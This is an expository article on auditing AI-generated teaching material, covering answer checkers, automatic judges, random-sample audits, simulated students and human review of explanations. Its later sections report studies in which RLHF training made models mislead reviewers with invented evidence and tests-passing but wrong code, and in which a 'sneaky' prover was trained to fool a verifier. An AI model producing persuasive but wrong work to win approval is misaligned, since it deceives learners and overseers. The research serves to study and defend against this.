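The algebra program can also check worked steps by solving each line. The lines 3x² = 12 and x² = 4 have the same two solutions, so the step between them is sound. The next line, x = 2, has only one solution, so the program would flag it. But if the model had written "halve the 4 and allow both signs, so x = ±2", the step would pass even though the reason is wrong. The program compares only the equations, so a person or a judge with a textbook's worked solution has to check the reasons.

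A programming exercise usually comes with instructions, a reference program and tests. Running the reference program against the tests shows whether the two agree. Running programs that should fail, such as an empty one and one for each common mistake, is just as important. If the exercise is to write a function that solves quadratic equations, a version that never reports "no real solutions" should fail at least one test. Someone also has to compare the tests with the instructions, in case the model got the task wrong.

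### Exactly one right option

In *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, Wang and Katsaggelos (2026) count a multiple-choice question as faulty unless exactly one option is valid. For example, a question might ask for a solution of 3x² − 12 = 0 and offer 2, −2, 4 and 6. The answer key lists 2, but −2 is also correct. Substituting all four options into the equation would reveal this fault, which checking only the keyed answer would miss. For a question in words, a reviewer can mark each option true or false before seeing the key.

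Wang and Katsaggelos also looked for factual errors, mathematical errors and explanations that contradicted the answer. They had a small model write questions and revise them after automatic detectors found problems. The error rate halved after one round and fell by over 90% after seven. The paper doesn't describe a human count of the remaining errors, so some questions may have passed the detectors and still contained errors.

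Each wrong option should also help the teacher identify the student's mistake. In the bakery problem, a student who answers 168 has found 30% of 560 and forgotten to add it on. A student who answers 590 has added 30 as if the percentage were a number of kilograms. If the writer records the mistake behind each option, a program can confirm that the mistake leads to that number, and teachers can say whether students often make it.

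### Facts and the textbook

A factual statement is easiest to check when the writer had to work from a known source. *TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes science questions for Class 8 in Bangladesh from the national textbook. The system first searches for relevant passages and writes no question if they cover too little of the topic, which happened for 2 of 16 test requests. After the system writes the questions, a model scores how well the passages support each one and puts the least supported first. The teacher sees the questions with the passages and scores, and decides which questions to keep.

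The ranking lets a teacher with little time start with the questions most likely to be wrong. A separate judge gave the system's questions an average of 0.96 out of 1 for agreement with the passages, compared with 0.68 for a simpler system. The simpler system searched the textbook and wrote questions without these extra stages. Three teachers rated the usefulness of the full system's questions at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.0 for the simpler system's.

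These results are better evidence for the system as a whole than for the ranking. Agreement with the passages fell to 0.79 without the scoring stage, which is hard to explain because, according to the paper, that stage leaves the questions unchanged. A check against the textbook also can't catch the textbook's own errors.

### What did people find in ChatGPT's solutions?

Pardos and Bhandari's *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* gives early figures on how many worked solutions fail a human check. They asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to solve 75 textbook problems. Six undergraduates checked whether the answer and steps were right and the language was suitable. On average, 24 of the 75 solutions (32%) failed.

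Every solution that failed had both a wrong answer and wrong steps, so comparing final answers with the textbook's would have caught them all. A human check took about 38 seconds on average, or 47 minutes for the whole set.

The researchers also tried majority voting, with ten solutions to each problem.

| Subject | Errors with one solution | Errors after voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
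| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

ChatGPT's first attempts were about as accurate in statistics as in elementary algebra, but voting helped much less in statistics. This suggests that ChatGPT repeated the same mistakes in statistics, which voting can't remove. The 13% is only about three of 24 problems, so it is a rough estimate.

Learners in the trial saw ChatGPT's solutions only after people had removed the bad ones. With these checked solutions, scores rose 17 points, compared with 12 points with human tutors' help and 2 with no help. The ChatGPT group also had more room to improve, since it started at 44% and the group without help started at 55%. They finished at 61% and 57%, respectively. The differences in starting scores were not statistically significant within any subject, but they are a reason to be cautious about the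 exact size of the gain.

### What have later models changed?

Current models rarely get school algebra wrong, so checking final answers finds far fewer errors than it did with GPT-3.5. More of the remaining faults are in parts that have no reference answer, such as hints. An accurate hint can still be faulty because it gives away the answer. In *Generating in-context, personalized feedback for intelligent tutors with large language models* (2025), 35% of the hints that GPT-4 wrote about students' algebra errors were too general, were incorrect or gave away the answer.

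*Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on hints. In one study, language models' hints for logic proofs were clear, consistent and 75% accurate, but they were poor at justifying a step or leading students towards an efficient proof. Tithi and colleagues argue that as models improve, the open question is becoming whether they can write hints that serve a teaching purpose.

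Teachers also found much to change in GPT-4's questions. *Generate-Filter-Edit* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of the 5,634 middle-school mathematics questions were ready to use, 19% needed revision and 12% had to be discarded. The teachers' edits were mostly light, often to make the mathematical language more formal.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones should need fewer corrections. The mathematics platform ASSISTments now lets teachers generate practice material with Claude, but it still leaves the selection and editing to them, according to its *From Lesson Planning to District Insights*.

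### Do automatic judges agree with teachers?

Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials to British schools, built an AI lesson-planning assistant called Aila and a judge to assess its lessons. In *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024), the judge used GPT-4o to score 4,985 lessons on 24 criteria, such as cultural bias and whether a quiz gets progressively harder. The wrong options in the quizzes scored poorly, so the researchers had teachers rate how close the options were to one another in 311 questions, using the judge's five-point scale.

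When explaining their ratings, the teachers said they disliked questions in which the right answer was the only positive one, had different grammar from the others, or repeated words from the question. They preferred wrong options that belonged to the same category as the right answer and reflected common misconceptions. The researchers added this guidance, with examples, to the judge's instructions.

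| Judge compared with teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 19% | 27% |
| Lower score | 75% | 62% |
| Higher score | 6% | 11% |
| Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The guidance helped, but agreement was still weak. It may be weaker on new questions, because the researchers drew the guidance from the same 311 questions they used to measure the improvement. Only one teacher rated each question, so it is unclear how well two teachers would have agreed.

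Clark and colleagues argue that an overly strict judge is better than an overly lenient one because it flags more potential problems. That is reasonable if teachers have time to review the flagged questions and these include most of the bad ones. With agreement this weak, teachers would spend much of that time on questions they consider fine.

The automatic check of GPT-4's algebra hints also seems to have been too strict. It passed only 35% of the feedback, although 65% of the hints had none of the three faults described above. If both figures cover the same hints, the check rejected at least 46% of the good ones.

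Oak's team later added what it had learned from the teachers to Aila's instructions, and Clark, Dowland and colleagues report in *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?* that this improved the quizzes. This is a sensible use of the ratings, but it makes the judge less independent. Once Aila and the judge follow the same guidance, a higher score may only mean that Aila has followed it, so the team needs new ratings from teachers to know whether the questions are better.

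Accuracy figures can also make a filter look better than it is. *Scalable Human–AI Workflow for Middle School Math Question Creation* describes a program, trained on the teachers' labels for the same 5,634 questions, that was 92% accurate at removing unusable questions. But teachers considered 88% of the questions usable, so a program that removed nothing would be 88% accurate on the same mix. The program was also 82% accurate at separating ready questions from those needing revision, but calling them all ready would be 78% accurate. The share of bad questions that the program catches would be more informative than its accuracy.

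### Testing generated explanations in ASSISTments

Worden and Heffernan compared how generated and teacher-written material affected students. Experienced educators helped refine the instructions for generating explanations and feedback. A language model then checked the generated material, and people reviewed some of it. ASSISTments randomly assigned students to receive generated material, teacher-written material or no help.

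The research involved about 50,000 students across three trials. Students did better with the generated material than with no help, and there was no reliable difference between the generated and teacher-written material. In one trial, students who received generated feedback were 16% more likely to correct their answer and 7% more likely to get the next problem right. Each item cost about 5 cents to generate.

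Tithi and colleagues credit the model-run check with removing error-prone explanations while maintaining students' results. The trials support the process as a whole, but even with a large number of students, the results don't show how much the check contributed, because the comparison groups received teacher-written help or no help rather than unchecked explanations.

In a smaller trial, GPT-4o wrote feedback on short answers from 322 students as they worked. Only encouraging messages consistently helped students on later problems. Other styles helped little or hurt, which Worden and Heffernan attribute to messages that gave away too much. A check for mathematical errors would not flag such messages.

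### When the references are right and the order is wrong

A course for professionals preparing for an NVIDIA certificate in AI agents shows the difference between checking facts and checking teaching. In *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026) describe using AI to draft the course and then running automatic checks with numerical targets.

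The paper reports that all 268 cross-references checked were valid and that accuracy was 95% on a sample of 20 examples. But only 5 of the 10 chapters met the target for teaching progression, and that problem was still unresolved when the paper was written. A review by subject experts was also planned but could not yet be fully documented.

A program can confirm that a reference's target exists, but the chapter may still introduce too many ideas at once. The authors' rule is to add one new difficulty per section. Someone who knows the subject and the students has to decide what counts as a new difficulty, because one obvious step for an engineer may be two for a beginner.

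The accuracy figure is also imprecise. If it means that one of the 20 examples was wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. All three learners who had taken the certificate exam passed, but three is too few to show that the weak chapters don't matter.

Difficulty is another problem for TeachMateGPT, which labelled 116 of its 143 multiple-choice questions as beginner level. The labels came from the instructions to the model, and Faria and colleagues had not tested the labels on students. The system also works only with text, so it can't write questions about circuit diagrams or labelled graphs, which are standard in the national exams. Even if every question were accurate, the set would give students too little practice with diagrams, and a teacher would have to look at the whole set to notice.

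### How would an audit of 2,000 exercises work?

Suppose a publisher has a model write 2,000 algebra exercises, each with an answer, worked steps and a short explanation. The publisher first decides to count wrong answers, invalid steps and false statements as errors, but not awkward sentences.

Programs then check all 2,000 exercises. They solve each equation, compare the result with the key and compare the lines of the worked solution. If 160 fail, people examine them, because the fault may be in the checking program. They repair or replace the bad exercises and run the programs again until all 2,000 pass.

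The remaining errors are ones the programs can't detect, such as the claim that an equation of this kind always has two solutions. To estimate how common they are, the publisher picks 300 exercises at random and has people read them in full. If they find no errors, the publisher can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

This is an example of the rule of three. When a random sample of n items contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n items is

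(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5%, so a clean sample would be unlikely if 1% of the exercises were faulty, and even less likely if more were. The 3 comes from the fact that (1 − r)ⁿ is close to e^(−rn) when r is small, and e^(−rn) is 5% when rn is about 3.

An error rate of 1% would still mean 20 faulty exercises. Smaller samples allow many more, as these slightly more exact limits show:

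| Exercises read, with no errors found | Upper limit on error rate | Faulty exercises possible in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | About 360 |
| 55 | 5.3% | About 110 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 60 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 20 |

The first two rows match the sample sizes in an audit of TeachMateGPT. Faria and colleagues checked 15 of its 143 multiple-choice questions and the opening scenarios of all 55 longer questions, and found no factual errors. Even if the 15 were a random sample, up to about 18% of the multiple-choice questions could contain errors. The audit checked every scenario in the set, so the 5.3% limit applies to new scenarios that the system writes in the same way.

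The sample must be random because errors tend to cluster. Suppose a book has 1,500 easy exercises with no errors and 500 hard ones, of which 40 are faulty, for an overall error rate of 2%. If the hard exercises are at the end, a reviewer who reads the first 300 exercises will find no errors. A random sample of 300 would include about 75 hard exercises and would miss all 40 errors less than 1% of the time.

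The publisher shouldn't estimate the error rate from exercises that a judge has flagged, because they are likely to be worse than the rest. Sampling only from exercises that the judge accepted would miss the faults in the others. The publisher can read the flagged exercises first to find errors, then estimate the error rate from a separate random sample of the whole set.

The upper limit rises to about 1.6% if the reviewers find one error in the random sample, and to about 2.6% if they find three. Correcting those exercises doesn't bring the limit back to 1%, because similar errors may remain among the 1,700 that nobody read. The publisher should look for the cause, repair every exercise it may have affected and draw a new sample.

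Reviewers miss errors too. If they catch only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 exercises gives a limit on the error rate of about 1.25%. The publisher can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the exercises. The limit for any one chapter is much higher, at about 10% if the 300 exercises include 30 from each of ten chapters.

Pardos and Bhandari recorded 38 seconds per solution. At that rate, reading 300 solutions would take just over three hours, and reading all 2,000 would take about 21 hours. Explanations may take longer to check, but reading everything could be worth the time for a textbook that thousands of students will use.

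### How many human checks can a judge save?

The publisher could also have a judge read all 2,000 exercises and use the human sample to correct the judge's acceptance rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines a standard way of doing this. If the judge accepts 92% of all the exercises, but people accept 3 percentage points more than the judge does in the random sample, the corrected estimate is 95%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach and includes the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates in the estimate.

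With this correction, fewer human checks can give an equally precise estimate. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Each human check is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

checks made without the judge. This is why a judge no more accurate than the model can at best halve the human work: *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that ρ² is then at most one half, so each human check counts for at most two.

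The saving can be much smaller. Suppose 95% of the exercises are sound, and the judge accepts 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Its verdicts are right 94% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.27, so the publisher would still need at least 220 human checks to match the precision of 300 without the judge.

In the paper's experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot conversations, the saving was almost always less than half. The clearest exceptions came when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

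The limit is looser when judging is much easier than solving. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, each human check could count as up to 20. A reliable answer key can make judging that easy for final answers but not for explanations, so the publisher should spend most of its human checking time on explanations.

The result also applies when a person does the quick checking. If 95% of the model's exercises are right and 90% of a hurried reviewer's verdicts are right, those verdicts can at most halve the work the publisher needs from an expert, however many verdicts the publisher collects.

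## Can learners' results show that an explanation is sound?

Reading explanations is likely to take most of the human time in an audit of teaching material, and readers still miss errors. Marking learners' answers is easier than checking the explanations themselves. If people solve new problems better after reading an explanation, that is some evidence that the explanation is sound, even if nobody has compared it with a reference.

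Learners' results are indirect evidence that an explanation is sound, because learners can do well for other reasons. They may have copied the answer from the explanation, or learned a false rule that works on the problems they were given. Researchers have mostly studied this check with simulated students, which are weaker models that receive a hint or explanation and then attempt a task.

### Scoring an explanation by what a student learns

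Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed measuring an explanation by how much it helps a student. Their example is a university admissions committee. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, then tries to predict its decisions on new ones. If the committee adds a reason to each past decision, the value of the reasons is

(accuracy after learning with reasons) − (accuracy after learning without them)

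where accuracy is the share of new cases on which the applicant predicts the committee's decision.

The student sees the explanations while learning but not during the test, because the explanations could give away the answers. Suppose a program explains its verdicts on film reviews by highlighting words. It could highlight the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. A student who saw the highlights during the test would score perfectly without learning anything about reviews.

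Pruthi and colleagues tried the method with phrases that people had marked in film reviews. A small language model trained on 600 reviews classified 75.5% of new ones correctly. Its score rose to 81.5% when training steered its attention towards the marked phrases, but was 75.2% when it learned to predict the marks as a second task. Because the phrases were the same in both cases, the measured value of an explanation depends on how the model uses it.

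Also, a high score shows only that the student can predict the teacher. For example, an applicant could learn to predict a prejudiced committee's decisions perfectly. A test of whether an explanation is right needs answers that don't come from whoever wrote the explanation.

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested student models on reasoning tasks with known answers. A large model explained ten examples to a small one, two at a time, and the small model then answered new questions without help. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. With examples but no explanations, it rose to 59%, so more than half of the gain came from seeing more examples.

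When a teacher model imitated false explanations, the student's accuracy was about 2 points lower than with honest ones. Accuracy fell to chance when the teacher chose to step in where its explanations hurt most. But an ordinary test could easily miss a 2-point difference, so scores may not reveal false explanations.

### How does a simulated student check a programming hint?

*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated student to decide which hints to show to people learning Python. GPT-4 wrote the hints, and the weaker GPT-3.5 played the student.

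The system first runs the learner's faulty program on the exercise's tests and records the first failure. GPT-4 then attempts ten repairs, and the system keeps the one that passes all the tests with the fewest changes. The system gives GPT-4 the failed test and the repaired program, and GPT-4 writes a detailed explanation of the fault and a one-sentence hint.

Next, GPT-3.5 tries to repair the faulty program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. Call the numbers of successful repairs n₁ and n₂. The system shows the hint to the learner only if

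n₂ ≥ n₁, and either n₂ ≥ 5 or n₂ ≥ n₁ + 3

If the hint fails, the system starts again, up to three times in all, and then leaves the learner to a human tutor.

One program was supposed to test whether a word reads the same backwards, but it reversed the original list and then compared the list with itself. GPT-4 explained that it should reverse a copy instead. With this explanation, GPT-3.5's successful repairs rose from two to six, and the system accepted the hint. For another program, which merged two strings, GPT-4 misdiagnosed the fault three times. GPT-3.5 repaired that program eight, six and five times without the explanations and never with them, so the system rejected all three hints.

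Two experienced tutors rated the hints for 79 faulty programs. A good hint had to be correct, useful and readable, without giving away too much. The table shows the share of delivered hints that were good and, in brackets, the share of programs that received a hint.

| Source of the hints | Basic algorithms | Text patterns | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66.0% (100%) | 85.4% (100%) | 78.3% (100%) |
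| GPT-4 with failed test and repair | 82.0% (100%) | 91.7% (100%) | 93.3% (100%) |
| The same, checked by GPT-3.5 | 94.7% (76%) | 97.6% (88%) | 95.5% (73%) |
| The same, checked by GPT-4 | 84.8% (92%) | 93.5% (96%) | 93.1% (97%) |
| Human tutors | 92.0% (100%) | 91.7% (100%) | 91.7% (100%) |

By these averages, the GPT-3.5 check cut bad hints from about 8.5 to 2.5, but it left 17 learners without a hint. GPT-4 was a worse simulated student because it often repaired the program even when the explanation was wrong.

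An explanation that has no effect can still pass the acceptance rule by luck, and the chance depends on the student's ability. If the student can repair the program 10% of the time, such an explanation passes about 3% of the time. If the student can repair it 70% of the time, the explanation passes about 60% of the time, because five repairs are almost certain and n₂ is at least as large as n₁ more often than not. With three tries, the chance of passing at least once rises to over 90%. A simulated student is therefore a useful check only on problems that it usually can't solve alone.

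The results are limited evidence about teaching because GPT-3.5 read the detailed explanation, which often states the repair, while a real learner would read only the one-sentence hint. The check therefore mostly tests whether GPT-4 diagnosed the fault correctly. GPT-3.5 also had instructions to stop and call the explanation bad if anything in it was wrong, so it was partly a judge. The zero repairs on the merging program could result from that instruction as well as from misleading advice. Phung and colleagues did not test the hints on students.

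### Rewarding explanations that a student can follow

A simulated student can also help train the model that writes the explanations. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a small model at the company Sakana AI, the teacher, to explain known solutions. The teacher receives a question and its worked solution, so it only has to write an explanation that connects them. A second small model, the student, then reads the question and the explanation.

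The reward has two terms. The first measures how much probability the student assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. For each token of the solution (a word or part of a word), the researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to it, then average the results. A token with a probability of 100% scores 0, and one with a probability of 10% scores −2.3.

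A teacher could maximise this term by copying the solution into the explanation. The second term penalises that by comparing two sets of probabilities for each token of the explanation: the teacher's, given the question and the solution, and the student's, given only the question and the explanation so far. The gap between them, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the teacher writes something that the student would not have expected without knowing the solution. The reward is

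R = (mean log-probability of the solution) − 3 × (mean divergence over the explanation)

Each mean also includes a small contribution from its worst token, so that one impossible leap can't hide among many easy steps.

Suppose a copied solution makes the right answer 99% likely and has a mean divergence of 1. Its reward is about −0.01 − 3 = −3.01. A step-by-step explanation that makes the right answer only 80% likely but has a mean divergence of 0.1 gets a much higher reward, about −0.22 − 0.3 = −0.52.

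To see whether the explanations taught anything, Cetin and colleagues trained new students on them and gave the students three tests, two in mathematics and one in graduate-level science.

| What the student learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.2 |
| Edited reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6 |
| Explanations trained with both terms | 49.5 |
| Explanations trained without the second term | 34.1 |

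Without the second term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its students did worse than they would have with no further training. This is the clearest evidence that a teacher can make the right answer likely without teaching. The lead over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is less certain, since on one of the tests it amounts to one extra problem out of 30.

The reward also predicted learning fairly well. Before training the teacher by reward, the researchers had it write 16 explanations of each problem and sorted them into sets by score. Students trained on the higher-scoring sets generally did better, with a correlation of over 0.89.

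But neither term measures whether the explanation is true. The second term penalises steps that surprise the student, and a mistake the student already tends to make doesn't surprise them. If the student is inclined to undo a square by halving, the step "halve the 4 to get x = 2" receives a small penalty and still leads to the right solution. False steps may be less likely to help on new problems, but only a test on such problems can show whether they are.

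### Do simulated students learn as people do?

All the students in these experiments were models, which differ from people in ways that matter more when the goal is to teach people. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which simulated students solved problems at different rates from real students and made different kinds of errors. In another study, teachers found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

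*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that a model playing a student with a misconception tends to drop the misconception at any sign that it is wrong, then works out the answer using its own knowledge. A person who believes that multiplying always makes numbers bigger won't usually abandon the belief because someone says "not quite", but a simulated student may, which would make a useless explanation look effective.

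Comparing two groups of simulated students can show how much of the improvement comes from the explanation. One group gets the explanation, and the other is told only that its answer was wrong. If both improve equally, the comparison gives no evidence that the explanation helped. Phung and colleagues compared the explanation with a plain request to repair the program, which told the model that something was wrong but not what, so their design largely has this control.

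*StudentSim* uses separate measures for how closely a simulated student matches a particular learner's record and whether it answers correctly after a tutor's guidance. A simulated student could do well on the second measure and still respond quite differently from the learner. Checking for this would take experiments that give real students the same guidance.

The marking can add errors too. In *Automatic Generation of Question Hints for Mathematics Problems using Large Language Models* (Tonga, Clement and Oudeyer, 2024), models wrote hints for simulated students on four school exercises, and GPT-4o marked the revised answers. If the marker accepts wrong answers, bad hints will seem to work. A program can usually compare answers in school mathematics with a reference answer, so there is little reason to take that risk.

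### Which questions expose a false rule?

Suppose a model writes in a multiplication lesson that "multiplying makes numbers bigger". A student who believes this could still correctly answer every exercise that uses only whole numbers above 1.

| Question | Answer from the false rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is 3 × 7 more or less than 7? | More | More (21) |
| Is 12 × 40 more or less than 40? | More | More (480) |
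| Is 1.5 × 8 more or less than 8? | More | More (12) |
| Is 0.5 × 8 more or less than 8? | More | Less (4) |

Only the last question exposes the rule, because it multiplies by a number below 1. A decimal above 1, as in 1.5 × 8, doesn't expose it. The wording also matters, since a student asked only to calculate 0.5 × 8 might follow the usual procedure and get 4 without using the rule.

Students who learned the false rule do as well on questions like the first three as students who learned a true one. Even a thousand correct answers to such questions therefore wouldn't change the odds that the lesson is sound.

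Testers also need far fewer students when the questions expose the rule. Suppose an ordinary test would show scores of 75% after a good lesson and 70% after a bad one. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,250 students in each group. If 90% of students answer the 0.5 × 8 question correctly after the good lesson and 30% after the bad one, fewer than 20 in each group would be enough. A publisher might be able to recruit 40 students for every explanation, but not thousands.

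But someone has to think of the question that exposes the false rule, and the corrected rule may still be false. "Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 makes the result smaller" gives the right answer to all four questions, but 0.5 × (−8) is −4, which is larger than −8. For a class that hasn't met negative numbers, the corrected rule may be good enough. So whether an explanation is sound depends partly on the range of problems the lesson is meant to cover.

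Poor results don't prove that an explanation is wrong either, but they are a reason to read it again. The explanations that Asher and colleagues tested didn't reliably improve beginners' scores, although nothing suggests that they were false.

### What happens when people judge explanations directly?

Some explanations don't lead to any question with a known answer, so people have to judge them by reading them. Judging them is harder when the writer knows more than the reader, and training the writer to win approval can make it harder still.

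*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people are likely to approve of. The researchers applied it to small models in two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and reviewers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

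The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. Reviewers became much more likely to accept wrong outputs:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

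The reviewers tried at least as hard after the training. They spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. But some wrong programs now passed every test a reviewer wrote, and the code was harder to read. On the passage questions, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

Wen and colleagues didn't tell the models to mislead people, but the training rewarded persuasive arguments equally whether they were right or wrong. When they trained on true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often. This is a reason not to train a model that writes lessons on students' ratings of how clear or helpful its explanations are. Several trials have found that students' ratings don't track what they learn.

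Training on correct answers alone can also make a model's solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to get school mathematics problems right, with no reward for clarity. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

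To make solutions easier to check, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, they first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it gets the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier is trained on the new solutions, including the incorrect ones that the previous verifier accepted.

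Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the model's original ones and more often correct. They were still correct less often than solutions from a model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

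The verifier's size mattered, as the simulated student's ability did for programming hints. The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to evaluate the solutions. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds.

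The game requires problems with known answers and counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches. A solution that halves the 4 and still reaches the right answer would count as correct, so training would not teach the verifier to reject it. The improvement in human judgments therefore applies mainly to solutions whose errors change the answer.

Flawed reasoning is also especially hard for people to catch when it reaches a correct conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, gave models and human experts arguments about whether a program was correct, and asked them to identify what was wrong with the flawed ones. Across all the flawed arguments, the best model named the true flaw 77% of the time and the experts 60%. When the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the model's rate fell to 40% and the experts' to 26%.

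Some of these misses may be differences of opinion, since the experts often disagreed about what the flaw was, and a language model decided whether two descriptions matched. But the drop is large, and it affects exactly the explanations whose flaws no exercise would expose. If readers of teaching material caught only 26% of such flaws and found none in a random sample of 300 explanations, they could conclude only that the rate of these flaws was below about 3.8%, or 1% if they missed nothing.

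Recchia and colleagues also found that recognising a flawed solution and naming its flaw are different skills. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. Anyone testing reviewers before relying on them should therefore also ask them to say where the error is.

### How should someone set the tasks?

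For the multiplication lesson, a teacher could write the test questions before seeing the model's lesson and work out the answers with a calculator. The model shouldn't see the questions. If the lesson uses 0.5 × 8 = 4 as an example, that question is useless as evidence because students can answer it from memory. The teacher would have to use a new one, such as 0.25 × 12. Questions like this are called held-out tasks because they have known answers but don't appear in the lesson.

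The teacher can test the questions by answering them with each false rule a student might pick up. If "multiplying makes numbers bigger" gets full marks, the set needs a question which that rule gets wrong. Programmers take the same precaution when they run a deliberately faulty program against a set of software tests.

Students should then answer without the lesson or a tutor, since gains in assisted practice can vanish in an exam, and preferably a week or more later. The teacher also needs a comparison group that received a different explanation or none. Without one, good results may show only that the students already knew the material.

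If a developer uses learners' results on a set of questions to train or select the writer, those questions no longer provide independent evidence. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests, and it wrote programs that passed people's tests but failed the full set. The developer then needs new questions after each round, and they should differ in kind from the old ones, because replacing 3 × 7 with 4 × 9 would leave the false rule undetected.

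Even a good set of questions tests only the statements that affect students' answers. A remark about who invented decimals doesn't affect how students multiply, and neither does a misleading comparison that they ignore. Subject experts need to read a random sample of the untested statements, with errors planted in it to measure how many they catch.

### Does success on checked topics carry over?

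A model whose explanations pass tests on many topics may deserve some trust on others, but how much depends on how people chose the tested topics. Suppose a publisher has explanations of 100 topics, and only 60 of the topics have questions with known answers. If tests that would catch any serious fault find none in those 60, the rate of serious faults on similar topics is probably below 5%. That limit doesn't apply to the other 40, because they differ from the 60 in having no questions with known answers.

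Some skill does seem to transfer. Cetin and colleagues had their teacher explain solutions to an arithmetic puzzle that it had never trained on. Students who learned from those explanations solved more puzzles than a model trained directly on the task. But these puzzles also had known solutions, so the result supports transfer between checkable subjects and doesn't extend to questions such as what caused a war.

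There is also evidence that reliability can vary a lot, even between neighbouring topics. GPT-4's unchecked hints were good 66% of the time for basic algorithms and 85% of the time for text patterns, although both topics were covered by beginners' exercises in the same programming language. In tests by Recchia and colleagues, Claude models were good at explaining errors in legal arguments, while GPT-4o and o3-mini did very poorly.

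The publisher can get direct evidence by choosing some of the 40 topics at random and paying for a proper check, either by building suitable tasks or by having several experts review each explanation. Even if the explanations for ten randomly chosen topics are all found sound, the fault rate among topics of that kind could still be as high as about 26%.
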